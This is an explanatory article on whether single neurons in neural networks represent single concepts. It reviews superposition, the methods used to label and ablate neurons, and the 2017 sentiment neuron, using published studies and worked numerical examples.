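# Do Single Neurons Stand for Single Concepts? Knowledge Neurons, the Sentiment Neuron and Similar Claims Reassessed

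## What does it mean to say that one neuron stands for one thing?

A neuron in an artificial neural network is one number in a hidden layer, which is a layer between input and output. Its value, called its activation, depends on what the network is processing. Researchers have reported neurons that seem to stand for one recognisable thing. One tracks the sentiment of a text, another responds to a particular person in photographs and in writing, and a handful appear to hold a fact such as a country's capital. Neuroscientists have reported similar findings for single cells in the human brain. If such findings held generally, people could interpret a network one neuron at a time and correct a piece of its knowledge by changing a few numbers.

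The main reason to doubt that one neuron stands for one thing is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more properties of their input than they have neurons, so most neurons help represent several at once. The dispute is partly about evidence, but it also arises because "stands for" covers several claims of very different strength.

### What a neuron does in a transformer

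Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. This vector is called the residual stream, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. The neurons are in the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately.

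Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output of an MLP layer as a sum over its neurons, leaving out constant terms:

MLP(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

Here x is the token's current vector. Neuron i has an input vector kᵢ and an output vector vᵢ, both fixed after training. The dot product x · kᵢ measures how far x points along kᵢ. Applying the nonlinear function f to this dot product gives the neuron's activation. The simplest choice of f, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The model multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation and adds the sum of these products to the residual stream. Llama 3 and other newer models use gated MLP layers, where the activation is a product of two values computed from x, but the output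 is still a sum of activations times output vectors. In the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each of the 12 MLP layers has 3,072 neurons.

On any given token, a neuron can only add more or less of a fixed vector. The words that vector makes more likely give some idea of what it does. One GPT-2 neuron promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi". When Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 words of 120 GPT-2 output vectors, the students could match 37% of the words to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. That is well above chance but far from one clear meaning per neuron. However, the students judged the words without context and probably missed some patterns.

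*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added, and it does no processing of its own. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model the stream carries output from a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

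### Features, directions and axes

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which has one axis for each neuron in a layer. If French has the direction W₁ and legal language has the direction W₂, a French contract produces roughly the activations x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the two features.

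Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out this picture in *Toy Models of Superposition* and concede that they have no fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count as a feature any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. They list evidence that some features are not straight-line directions, and treat the linear picture as a useful approximation.

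A single neuron is also a direction, the one along its own axis. Whether that direction deserves special attention depends on the layer. Nothing in the architecture singles out the axes of the residual stream. If one rotated the whole space, and rotated the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. However, in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that individual coordinates of the stream do have special significance in trained models. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately.

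In the hidden layer of an MLP, the axes matter because the activation function f acts on each neuron's value separately. For example, ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0), but it would discard different information if the space were rotated first. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. It makes training more likely to align features with neurons, though it does not guarantee that they will align. The recent case for neurons as units of analysis starts from this point.

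### Why neurons might share

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition means using these extra directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. This causes interference, because when one feature is active, the readings of overlapping features shift as well. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, overlapping ones seldom occur together and interference stays low.

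To find out when a network would store more features than it has dimensions, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress artificial features into a narrow hidden layer and then reconstruct them. They controlled how often features occurred and how much an error on each one counted. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were always present gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. When they were absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

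Those hidden layers were linear, so they had no privileged axes. Another version had ten features and five neurons, with a ReLU on the hidden layer as in a transformer's MLP. When each feature occurred at least half the time, every neuron represented only one feature. When features occurred roughly 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the remaining two. At 12%, one of the five neurons still represented only one feature, and at 8% none did.

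The prediction for real networks is that frequent, important features tend to get their own neurons while rarer ones share, and that one model can contain both kinds of neuron. If so, a property relevant to most of what a model reads is more likely to have its own neuron than the capital of one country. How far the prediction applies to real networks is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues point out that the hidden ReLU isn't useful in this toy network, which will bypass it if possible, and Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

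### Polysemantic does not mean superposed

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and one that responds to only one thing is monosemantic. People often confuse polysemanticity, which researchers observe, with superposition, which is one explanation for it. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But finding polysemantic neurons doesn't prove superposition, because a neuron can come to look polysemantic in at least three other ways.

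A network with fewer features than neurons may still represent them along directions that do not line up with individual neurons. Suppose a layer has to multiply two numbers, x and y. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4, a natural solution uses neurons that respond to x + y and to x − y. A researcher who varies x and y one at a time will find neurons that respond to both, although the problem has only two dimensions and the layer has enough neurons to represent them separately. A network may also represent properties non-linearly, for instance by using the same direction for one thing at low activation and another at high activation. Or it may memorise its data in something like a binary code, where each neuron is a digit and there are no separate features to find.

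These are mostly possibilities in principle, but Barez and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. It matters which explanation is right because a linear change of coordinates can give each feature its own axis when a few independent features merely lie at an angle to the axes, but not under superposition, where there are more features than axes.

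### A neuron that looks clean and is not

A hidden layer with two neurons and no activation function might represent three equally common and equally important features: French text, legal text and cookery. Elhage and colleagues note that the best arrangement of three such features in two dimensions is an equilateral triangle. Because the layer is linear, the triangle could sit at any angle, but in this example one corner lies on the axis of neuron 1.

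| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cookery | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of the two activations with that feature's direction and discards negative results. An English contract gives activations of (−0.5, 0.87). Its score for law is 1 (0.25 from neuron 1 plus about 0.75 from neuron 2), and its scores for French and cookery are both negative. The network can therefore recover three features from two neurons without error if only one feature is present at a time. A French contract has two features, French and law, so the activations become (0.5, 0.87) and each of those features scores about 0.5 instead of 1.

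Suppose a researcher sorts many single-feature texts by the activation of neuron 1. The top texts are all French, so "the French neuron" seems a fair name. But a value of −0.5 also indicates that the text is about law or cookery, and that value supplies a quarter of the score for either topic, so switching the neuron off would weaken both scores. Neuron 2 would look like a law neuron by the same method, though its most negative values indicate cookery. The researcher would not find cookery at all, because it is not among the top examples of any neuron.

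The activation of a plain ReLU neuron cannot be misleading in quite this way because it is never negative, but neurons in gated layers can have large negative activations.

### Switching a neuron off

Experimenters test what a neuron contributes by changing it and observing the output, because activations alone cannot show this. The most common test is ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a dataset, and resampling ablation uses its activation on another input.

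The choice of replacement value affects the result. If a neuron's activation is 0.4 on ordinary text and 3 on French, zero ablation removes the French signal but also the baseline of 0.4, which later layers may depend on. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) generally recommends resampling, which takes values from another prompt, partly because these values tend to keep the model closer to states that occur in normal use. Resampling also lets the experimenter choose what to remove. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Activations from "The Louvre is in" change the landmark but keep the language and the kind of question, while activations from an Italian version of the original sentence change the language but keep the landmark.

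If replacing a neuron's value with a foreign one breaks the behaviour, the neuron was necessary to maintain it. If copying the original value into a run on a different prompt brings the behaviour back, the neuron is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. When either of two neurons can produce the behaviour, removing one changes nothing. Some models also have backup components that become active when another component fails. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that these compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the neuron contributed little.

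### Six claims in one phrase

"Neuron N is the X neuron" can mean any of the following:

1. It responds to X: its activation is high when X is present.
2. X is decodable from it: someone who knew only its activation could tell whether X is present.
3. Changing it changes output that has to do with X.
4. X needs it: without the neuron, the model fails at X.
5. It does nothing else: without the neuron, everything apart from X goes on as before.
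6. X is stored there: the information sits in the neuron's own weights, and the neuron does not merely relay what other parts have worked out.

Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. A list of a neuron's top-activating examples supports the claim that it responds to X but provides little evidence about the other five. Storage is the hardest to show. The activation of a neuron late in the model already reflects what earlier components computed, so restoring it can restore the right answer even if the neuron only passes that answer along.

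Superposition doesn't weaken the claim about response, since neuron 1 in the example does respond to French. It hardly weakens the claim about changing output either, because increasing neuron 1's activation would still raise the score for French, though it would also lower the scores for law and cookery. Decoding becomes somewhat less accurate, because features that occur together interfere with each other's readings, as they did in the French contract. The claim that X needs the neuron becomes doubtful when X is spread over many neurons that each contribute a little. In the triangle, French would fail without neuron 1, but law would keep three-quarters of its strength.

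When features share a neuron, superposition directly contradicts the claim that the neuron does nothing else. The claim that a single neuron stores a fact is only slightly stronger. If a fact lies along a direction that spans hundreds of neurons, and each of those neurons also serves many other facts, the layer may well store the fact, but no single neuron does.

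## How are concepts assigned to neurons, and how do the methods mislead?

Most claims about single neurons begin with someone running a network on a large collection of texts or images, recording one neuron's activation throughout, and looking for a name that fits the inputs where activation is high. These observational methods differ in who proposes the name and how much of the neuron's activity they check it against. They measure only the neuron's response to inputs, whereas attribution methods such as integrated gradients, which researchers used to find "knowledge neurons", estimate its effect on the output.

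### Reading the top examples

The simplest method is to read the ten or twenty inputs that activate a neuron most. If they are all about cricket, researchers call the neuron "the cricket neuron".

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four collections of text for the sentences that most strongly activated the same neurons. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia opened with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. Those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have had a convincing label for the neuron.

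To find out how common this was, they had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. The annotators did not know whether a set held a neuron's top examples, the top examples for a random direction in the same space, or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random direction sets and 14% of the random sentence sets. The patterns were therefore real but no more common for neurons than for random directions. Across the four collections, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

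Bolukbasi and colleagues' proposed explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, even if nothing about that topic increases along the direction. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the neighbours differ between collections. Some neurons did have a more stable meaning. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance.

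These neurons were coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence. They were not MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis, so the finding that random directions did as well as neurons may not hold for MLP neurons. The dependence on the dataset is a more general risk, because it comes from looking only at the inputs that produce extreme activations.

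### What the top examples leave out

Top examples also hide how often a neuron fires on something else. Suppose one token in 1,000 belongs to some concept, and a neuron fires on 90% of those tokens and 0.5% of all others. In a million tokens, it fires on 900 of the 1,000 concept tokens and 4,995 of the 999,000 others, so only about 15% of its firings are on the concept. Yet if it fires more strongly on the concept than on anything else, every top example will be a concept token.

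How much the other firings matter depends on their strength. If the activation were 5 on concept tokens and 1 on the other tokens where the neuron fires, a researcher who ignored everything below 3 would have an excellent detector. But the weak activations would still affect the model's computation. Over the million tokens, they would add up to 4,995 and the strong ones to 4,500, so slightly more than half of what the neuron writes to the residual stream would come from tokens unrelated to the concept.

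A balanced test would not reveal this either. On 1,000 concept tokens and 1,000 others, the neuron would fire 900 times on the concept and five times on the rest, so over 99% of its activations would be on the concept.

### Scoring units against labelled concepts

Researchers can make the naming less subjective by starting from a fixed list of concepts and measuring how well each unit matches them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for image networks in *Network Dissection*. Each unit is a channel, which applies the same detector at every position in the image and so produces a map of activations. They compared these maps with images in which people had marked objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours. A unit gets the label "dog" if its map agrees well with the regions marked "dog".

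The longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also tested whether units matched the labels better than random combinations of units did. It concluded that units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes. The result for BERT was the opposite, but both could be right, since the two studies looked at different kinds of network and axis.

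The method can only find concepts on its list. It also isn't designed for units that match several concepts, as Gupta and Kumar point out in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025). They describe a channel in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, whose top image patches split 54% to 46% between column-like structures and foliage, so either label would fit only about half of them.

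### Having a language model write the description

A fixed list is even more limiting for text, and reading examples by hand is slow when a model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 was given excerpts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The average score was only 0.151, but about 1,700 neurons scored 0.8 or more.

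Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of those 1,700 neurons, which were supposedly the best-explained 0.6% in the model. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit the description and write sentences containing them, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron did fire, and checked whether it fit the description. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fit its description, and only 50% of the phrases it fired on matched the description.

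The test was strict, because it counted any activation above zero as firing. But many of the errors were not borderline. One neuron described as "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it missed weekdays that did not follow "on". Another, described as responding to small or minor changes, fired about as strongly on major ones. In a sample of 100 descriptions with errors of this kind, at least six involved opposites. More often, the neuron fired on a coherent concept unrelated to the description.

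A description can get a high score despite such errors because ten excerpts rarely include the cases that would expose them. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If 1% of excerpts contain it, there is a 95% chance that none of the five does. Researchers at EleutherAI make a similar point about a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it can still achieve a high correlation.

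Huang and colleagues also tested whether the described neurons had the expected effect on the output. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a set of neurons carries the year, giving those neurons the values they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. For several concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, the researchers ranked the neurons by how well their descriptions fit the concept and swapped the values of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. Content-matched controls use a similar swap, but with values from other inputs of the same kind.

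On most tasks, neurons chosen by description changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Numbers were the exception, but even there, choosing neurons by description worked much worse than choosing those whose activations best tracked the concept in the test sentences. So the layers contained neurons that mattered, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. This is evidence against single neurons carrying these concepts alone, though ablating one might still make the right answer less likely.

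### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a concept from activations. A linear probe on a single neuron can learn little more than a cut-off and whether high or low values indicate the concept. Using a probe is fairer than counting every value above zero as a firing, but a probe's success can also mislead.

Huang and colleagues trained probes on their 300 descriptions, using either the neurons whose descriptions best matched the concept or neurons picked at random from a layer. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the two percentages above into one number (1 is perfect).

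| Input | Matching neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron, no probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| One neuron, with probe | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 4 neurons, with probe | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 neurons, with probe | 0.73 | 0.69 |

When probes used 16 neurons, it made little difference to their performance whether the neurons' descriptions were related to the concept. This is expected if the layer spreads information about most concepts over many neurons. A successful probe therefore shows that the concept can be decoded from those neurons, but not that they have any special connection to it. A probe supports a claim about a particular neuron only if it does much better than probes on other neurons from the same layer.

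### Better descriptions, same blind spot

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce improved on OpenAI's method and applied it to all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. Neurons in this model's gated layers can have large negative activations, so they described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. For example, one neuron has large positive activations on text about the eastern United States and the Eastern Sierra, and large negative activations on text about the Pacific Northwest.

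For each end of a neuron's activation range, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions from 10 to 20 top excerpts. A second model, the simulator, predicted activations from each candidate, and the method kept the candidate whose predictions correlated best with the real activations. This cost about five cents per neuron. Writing many candidates helps because plausible descriptions can vary widely in quality. For one neuron, a description citing "mentions of stability, reliability" and similar ideas scored 0.08, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

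To compare the descriptions with human ones, an expert from the team described 100 random neurons, spending about 3.6 minutes on each. The machine descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. This comparison somewhat favours the machine, because Choi and colleagues had trained the simulator on machine-written descriptions and the expert tried only about three descriptions per neuron. With a simulator that had no such training, the scores fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the machine did better on 65 of the 100 neurons. The machine seems about as good as a person working quickly from the same excerpts.

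The remaining problem is that the excerpts used for scoring include little ordinary text. The scores come from 20 top excerpts and five random ones. The random excerpts contain at most 65 tokens each, or about 325 in total, and the neuron in the base-rate example would misfire on only one or two of those tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions don't cover a neuron's full behaviour, and they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

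### The best of thousands

Many single-neuron findings come from a search in which a researcher chooses a concept, checks every neuron in a model and reports the one that fits best. With enough neurons, some will fit well by chance.

Suppose someone has 100 texts, each rated for some property, and a model with 458,752 neurons, none of which has anything to do with that property. The correlation between a neuron's activation and the ratings will usually be within about 0.1 of zero. But if the neurons vary independently, the best correlation will be roughly 0.45, high enough to look like a discovery. Real neurons are partly redundant, so the effective number of candidates is smaller, but this lowers the best correlation only a little because it rises slowly with the number of candidates. Using 10,000 texts instead would lower the best chance correlation to about 0.05. Researchers can also pick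 the neuron on one set of texts and test it on another, where a chance match will disappear. When Choi and colleagues checked 100 of their winning descriptions on fresh excerpts, the scores changed by only 0.04 on average, so luck explains little of their result.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) shows how much choosing the best of a few descriptions can raise a score. PRISM gives every neuron five descriptions and tests each one by having a language model generate text that fits it. A description's score is the chance that the neuron is more active on such a text than on an ordinary one, so 0.5 means the description is useless. For GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85, against 0.64 for OpenAI's single descriptions. However, when the researchers gave neurons descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65. The average over all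 five was 0.65 for the real descriptions and 0.52 for the borrowed ones. PRISM's descriptions therefore contain real information, but a typical one is no better than OpenAI's, and most of the apparent advantage comes from choosing the best of five.

### How many meanings does a neuron have?

One description may not cover everything a neuron responds to, so some methods allow several. Three recent examples are PRISM, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) and Gupta and Kumar's polysemanticity index. All three group material connected with a neuron's high activations and treat each group as a candidate meaning.

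| Source | Model | What it groups | Groups allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Three language models, 200 neurons in each of four layers | Sentences from descriptions by GPT-4o | No fixed number | About 4.5 to 5.5 per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B |
| *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* | GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% | Always five | No count, only how similar the five descriptions are |
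| Gupta and Kumar | ResNet-50 | The 50 top image patches | Two to five | Two or three for most high-scoring channels |

These numbers depend heavily on the counting rules. NeuronScope groups statements about the neuron rather than the inputs that activate it, so the count depends partly on how GPT-4o phrases them. It lists three meanings for one Llama neuron: the town name "Rolla", the names of towns known for a particular institution, and the names of any towns. Each includes the one before it, and most people would call them one meaning at three levels of detail. The method of Choi and colleagues gave the same neuron a single description, the names of certain US cities, often in connection with a university. Liu and colleagues also chose the neurons in each layer that were active most often, and these neurons may not be typical.

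PRISM makes five groups even for a neuron that responds to only one thing, so it cannot count a neuron's meanings. It can still identify neurons whose five descriptions have little in common. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities, personal experiences and the words "a" and "an". The researchers found no consistent trend across layers and models in how similar the descriptions were. Their check against human judgement was very small, with one co-author rating six cases.

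Gupta and Kumar's index is high when a channel's top patches form well-separated groups, the groups match different image classes, and each group is easy to name. It assumes from the start that there is more than one group. They compare the separation of the groups with their separation after a random rotation of the data, but a rotation leaves all distances unchanged and so should not affect the separation. The ranking of channels is also unstable. Rankings from 40 patches and from 50 had a correlation of only about 0.4, and when the text model used to score how easy the groups are to name was changed, the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.21.

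They did run an experiment that the other two lack. For ten high-scoring channels, they replaced the most activating patch of an image with another patch. The activation rose when the new patch came from the same group and fell when it came from the channel's other group. This shows that the grouping captures some of what activates the channel in a given image, though not what the channel contributes to the output.

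## Is there a sentiment neuron?

The best-known claim about a single neuron in a language model came from a probe. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network at OpenAI to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. The network was trained without sentiment labels, yet one of its 4,096 units closely tracked whether a review was favourable. The unit became known as the sentiment neuron.

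### How the unit came to light

The network was a multiplicative LSTM (long short-term memory), a variant of a design that was common before the transformer. An LSTM reads text in order and carries its memory forward in a fixed set of units. This one had a single layer and read one byte at a time, which in English usually means one character. After each byte, every unit updates its stored value:

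new value = f × old value + i × candidate

The network was trained for a month on 82 million reviews. It computes f, i and the candidate separately for each unit, using the current byte and the state of all the units one step earlier. A unit keeps its old value when f is near 1 and i is near 0, and loses it when f is near 0.

Radford and colleagues then ran the network over labelled texts, took the 4,096 stored values after the last byte, and trained a linear classifier on them. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier got 91.8% right, compared with 90.2% for the previous best, an ensemble of 30 models. According to OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units, which led them to the one that mattered most.

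A simple cut-off on that unit's value classified 92.30% of full-length IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. After most reviews, the unit's value was either clearly high or clearly low. Luck can't explain this accuracy, because even the best of 4,096 irrelevant units would get only about 51% of 25,000 reviews right.

The unit's value also changed as the network read. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" shifted it sharply, and it often changed again at the end of a sentence.

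To test the unit's effect on output, Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1 or −1 while the network wrote reviews. The reviews were mostly praise at 1 and mostly complaints at −1. They printed random samples but did not measure how often the reviews matched the intended sentiment. Three of the negative samples open with praise, such as "Great little item", before turning to a complaint.

### Why the classifier settled on one unit

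The classifier used few units partly because Radford and colleagues trained it with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the classifier's weights, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). Training minimises the classifier's errors and this penalty together.

Suppose that s is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. Unit A has the value s and unit B has the value 0.8s, so either unit alone is enough to classify every review. To output s, the classifier needs weights that satisfy w_A + 0.8w_B = 1. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, is 1 if the classifier uses only A, 1.25 if it uses only B, and somewhere in between for any mixture of positive weights. The penalty is therefore smallest when all the weight is on A. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, would give A a weight of 0.61 and B a weight of 0.49, because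 two medium weights have a smaller sum of squares than one large weight.

When units largely duplicate each other, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and set the weights of the rest to zero. A weight of zero therefore doesn't mean that a unit lacks the information. If the units were noisy in different ways, combining them would reduce errors, and the penalty might keep more than one.

The penalty did not create the sentiment unit, because it applied only to the classifier and left the LSTM unchanged. It also doesn't affect the unit's accuracy when used by itself. Radford and colleagues also suggested that the unit held almost all the sentiment information the model retained, since adding the other 4,095 units improved accuracy by only 0.58 points. But the gain could be small because the other units hold much of the same information. In the example, adding B to A improves nothing, even though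 B alone does just as well as A.

### Removing the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by training classifiers without the sentiment unit. They used OpenAI's trained network and four collections of reviews: SST and MR (short film reviews), CR (product reviews) and IMDB. The table shows each classifier's accuracy as a percentage.

| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
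|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 points. Donnelly and Roegiest suggest that the unit may hinder performance on SST, but the difference there is about two test sentences. On IMDB, the unit alone did nearly as well as the full set of units, as in the original study. On the other three collections it was about three points worse, which on SST amounts to 39% more errors.

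They also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit alone. This shows that information about sentiment is widespread in the network, but not that the network contains hundreds of sentiment neurons. If 100 units each classify only 55% of texts correctly and their errors are independent, a classifier that adds up their activations can reach about 90%. A few other units did rival the sentiment unit individually, which is more direct evidence that it isn't unique.

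Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input. The LSTM still ran with the unit in place, and every unit's update depends on the state of all the others, so some of the other units may have picked up sentiment from this one. Neither study tested this, which would require holding the unit at its average value while the network reads and then measuring how much sentiment the others still carry.

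### Sensitivity to the end of the text

Donnelly and Roegiest suspected that the last few words had too much influence on the network's final state. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" instead reduced it to 72.16%. On IMDB, where the texts are about ten times as long, one extra word made little difference, but ten reduced accuracy to between 50% and 53%, about chance.

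A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text was hardly affected. It scored 88.03% on the original SST sentences and about 89% with either word added. So the network had represented the earlier sentiment, but its final state no longer reflected it reliably.

These tests used all the units, so they don't measure the sentiment unit's own errors. The results are still consistent with Radford and colleagues' description of the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. "The sentiment of the last few sentences" may be a more accurate label than "the sentiment of the review".

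### Which claims the evidence supports

Of the six claims that the name "sentiment neuron" can imply, the first two are well supported for reviews. The unit responds to sentiment, and an observer can read sentiment from it, though not only from it. The claim that changing the unit changes the output also has support, but only from a few printed samples. In those samples, the researchers held the unit constant for a whole text, which doesn't happen when the network runs normally.

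The classifier can detect sentiment without the unit, but whether the network needs the unit for sentiment in its own predictions has not been tested. The claim that the unit does nothing else is also untested, since Radford and colleagues looked only at whether the generated reviews were positive or negative. A proper test would also measure whether holding the unit at a fixed value makes the network worse at predicting text unrelated to sentiment.

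This unit keeps a temporary record of the text so far, so "storage" is a poor description of what it does. The knowledge that "horrendous" is a negative word has to be in the network's weights. Since the network reads one byte at a time, other units probably help piece together the word before the sentiment unit can react.

### Why a clean unit might form here

Other training runs have produced a similar unit. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own version of the network and found one with the sign reversed, so that high values indicated negative sentiment. A reproduction by the chip company Nvidia had the same reversed sign. The sign is arbitrary, but something about the set-up seems to make such a unit likely to form.

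One likely reason is the training text. Nearly every product review expresses a sentiment, and knowing it helps to predict many of the words that follow. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, frequent and important features tended to get their own neurons. Sentiment would be much less useful for predicting encyclopaedia articles or computer code, so a network trained on more varied text might not develop a neuron for it.

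The network's abilities were narrow. On Yelp reviews of businesses, it did slightly worse than a simple classifier based on common word sequences, even when all its units were used. Radford and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of topics such as hospitality and location in the product reviews it was trained on.

The architecture may also have helped, as they suggest. The update equation acts on each unit separately, so an LSTM's memory has a privileged basis. The network can easily keep sentiment for hundreds of bytes if one unit stores it and that unit's forget gate f stays near 1. If sentiment shared its units with information that the network soon has to discard, it would be harder to discard that information without losing the sentiment.

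These explanations are plausible but untested. The toy networks also differ from the LSTM in an important way. When a feature had its own neuron in a toy network, no other neuron represented it, but sentiment could be read from many of the LSTM's units. Some of those units may only track things that correlate with sentiment, such as complaints about delivery.

In its post, OpenAI said it believed the phenomenon was a general property of certain large predictive networks. *BARTSmiles* (2022) offers a limited comparison from chemistry. It applied a classifier with an L1 penalty to a transformer trained on text descriptions of molecules. On one easy task, a single coordinate of the last layer's output scored only 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but seven coordinates scored 0.987.

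### Sentiment as a direction in transformers

In transformers, researchers have found sentiment most clearly as a direction in the residual stream. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for this direction in several families of open models (*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, 2024; 2023 preprint titled *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*). They started from short film reviews built around positive and negative adjectives. One method sorts the activations into two clusters and takes the line between their centres. Several other methods gave similar directions.

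To test whether the models used this direction, they replaced each token's value along it with the average, in every layer of Pythia-2.8b, an open language model. They used only SST texts that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Doing the same with random directions changed accuracy by less than one point. Much of the sentiment information was at punctuation marks, which have no sentiment of their own. Replacing the values only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%.

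This is compatible with the 2017 finding, where the useful direction happened to lie along one unit's axis. The architecture of a transformer's residual stream does not make such an alignment more likely.

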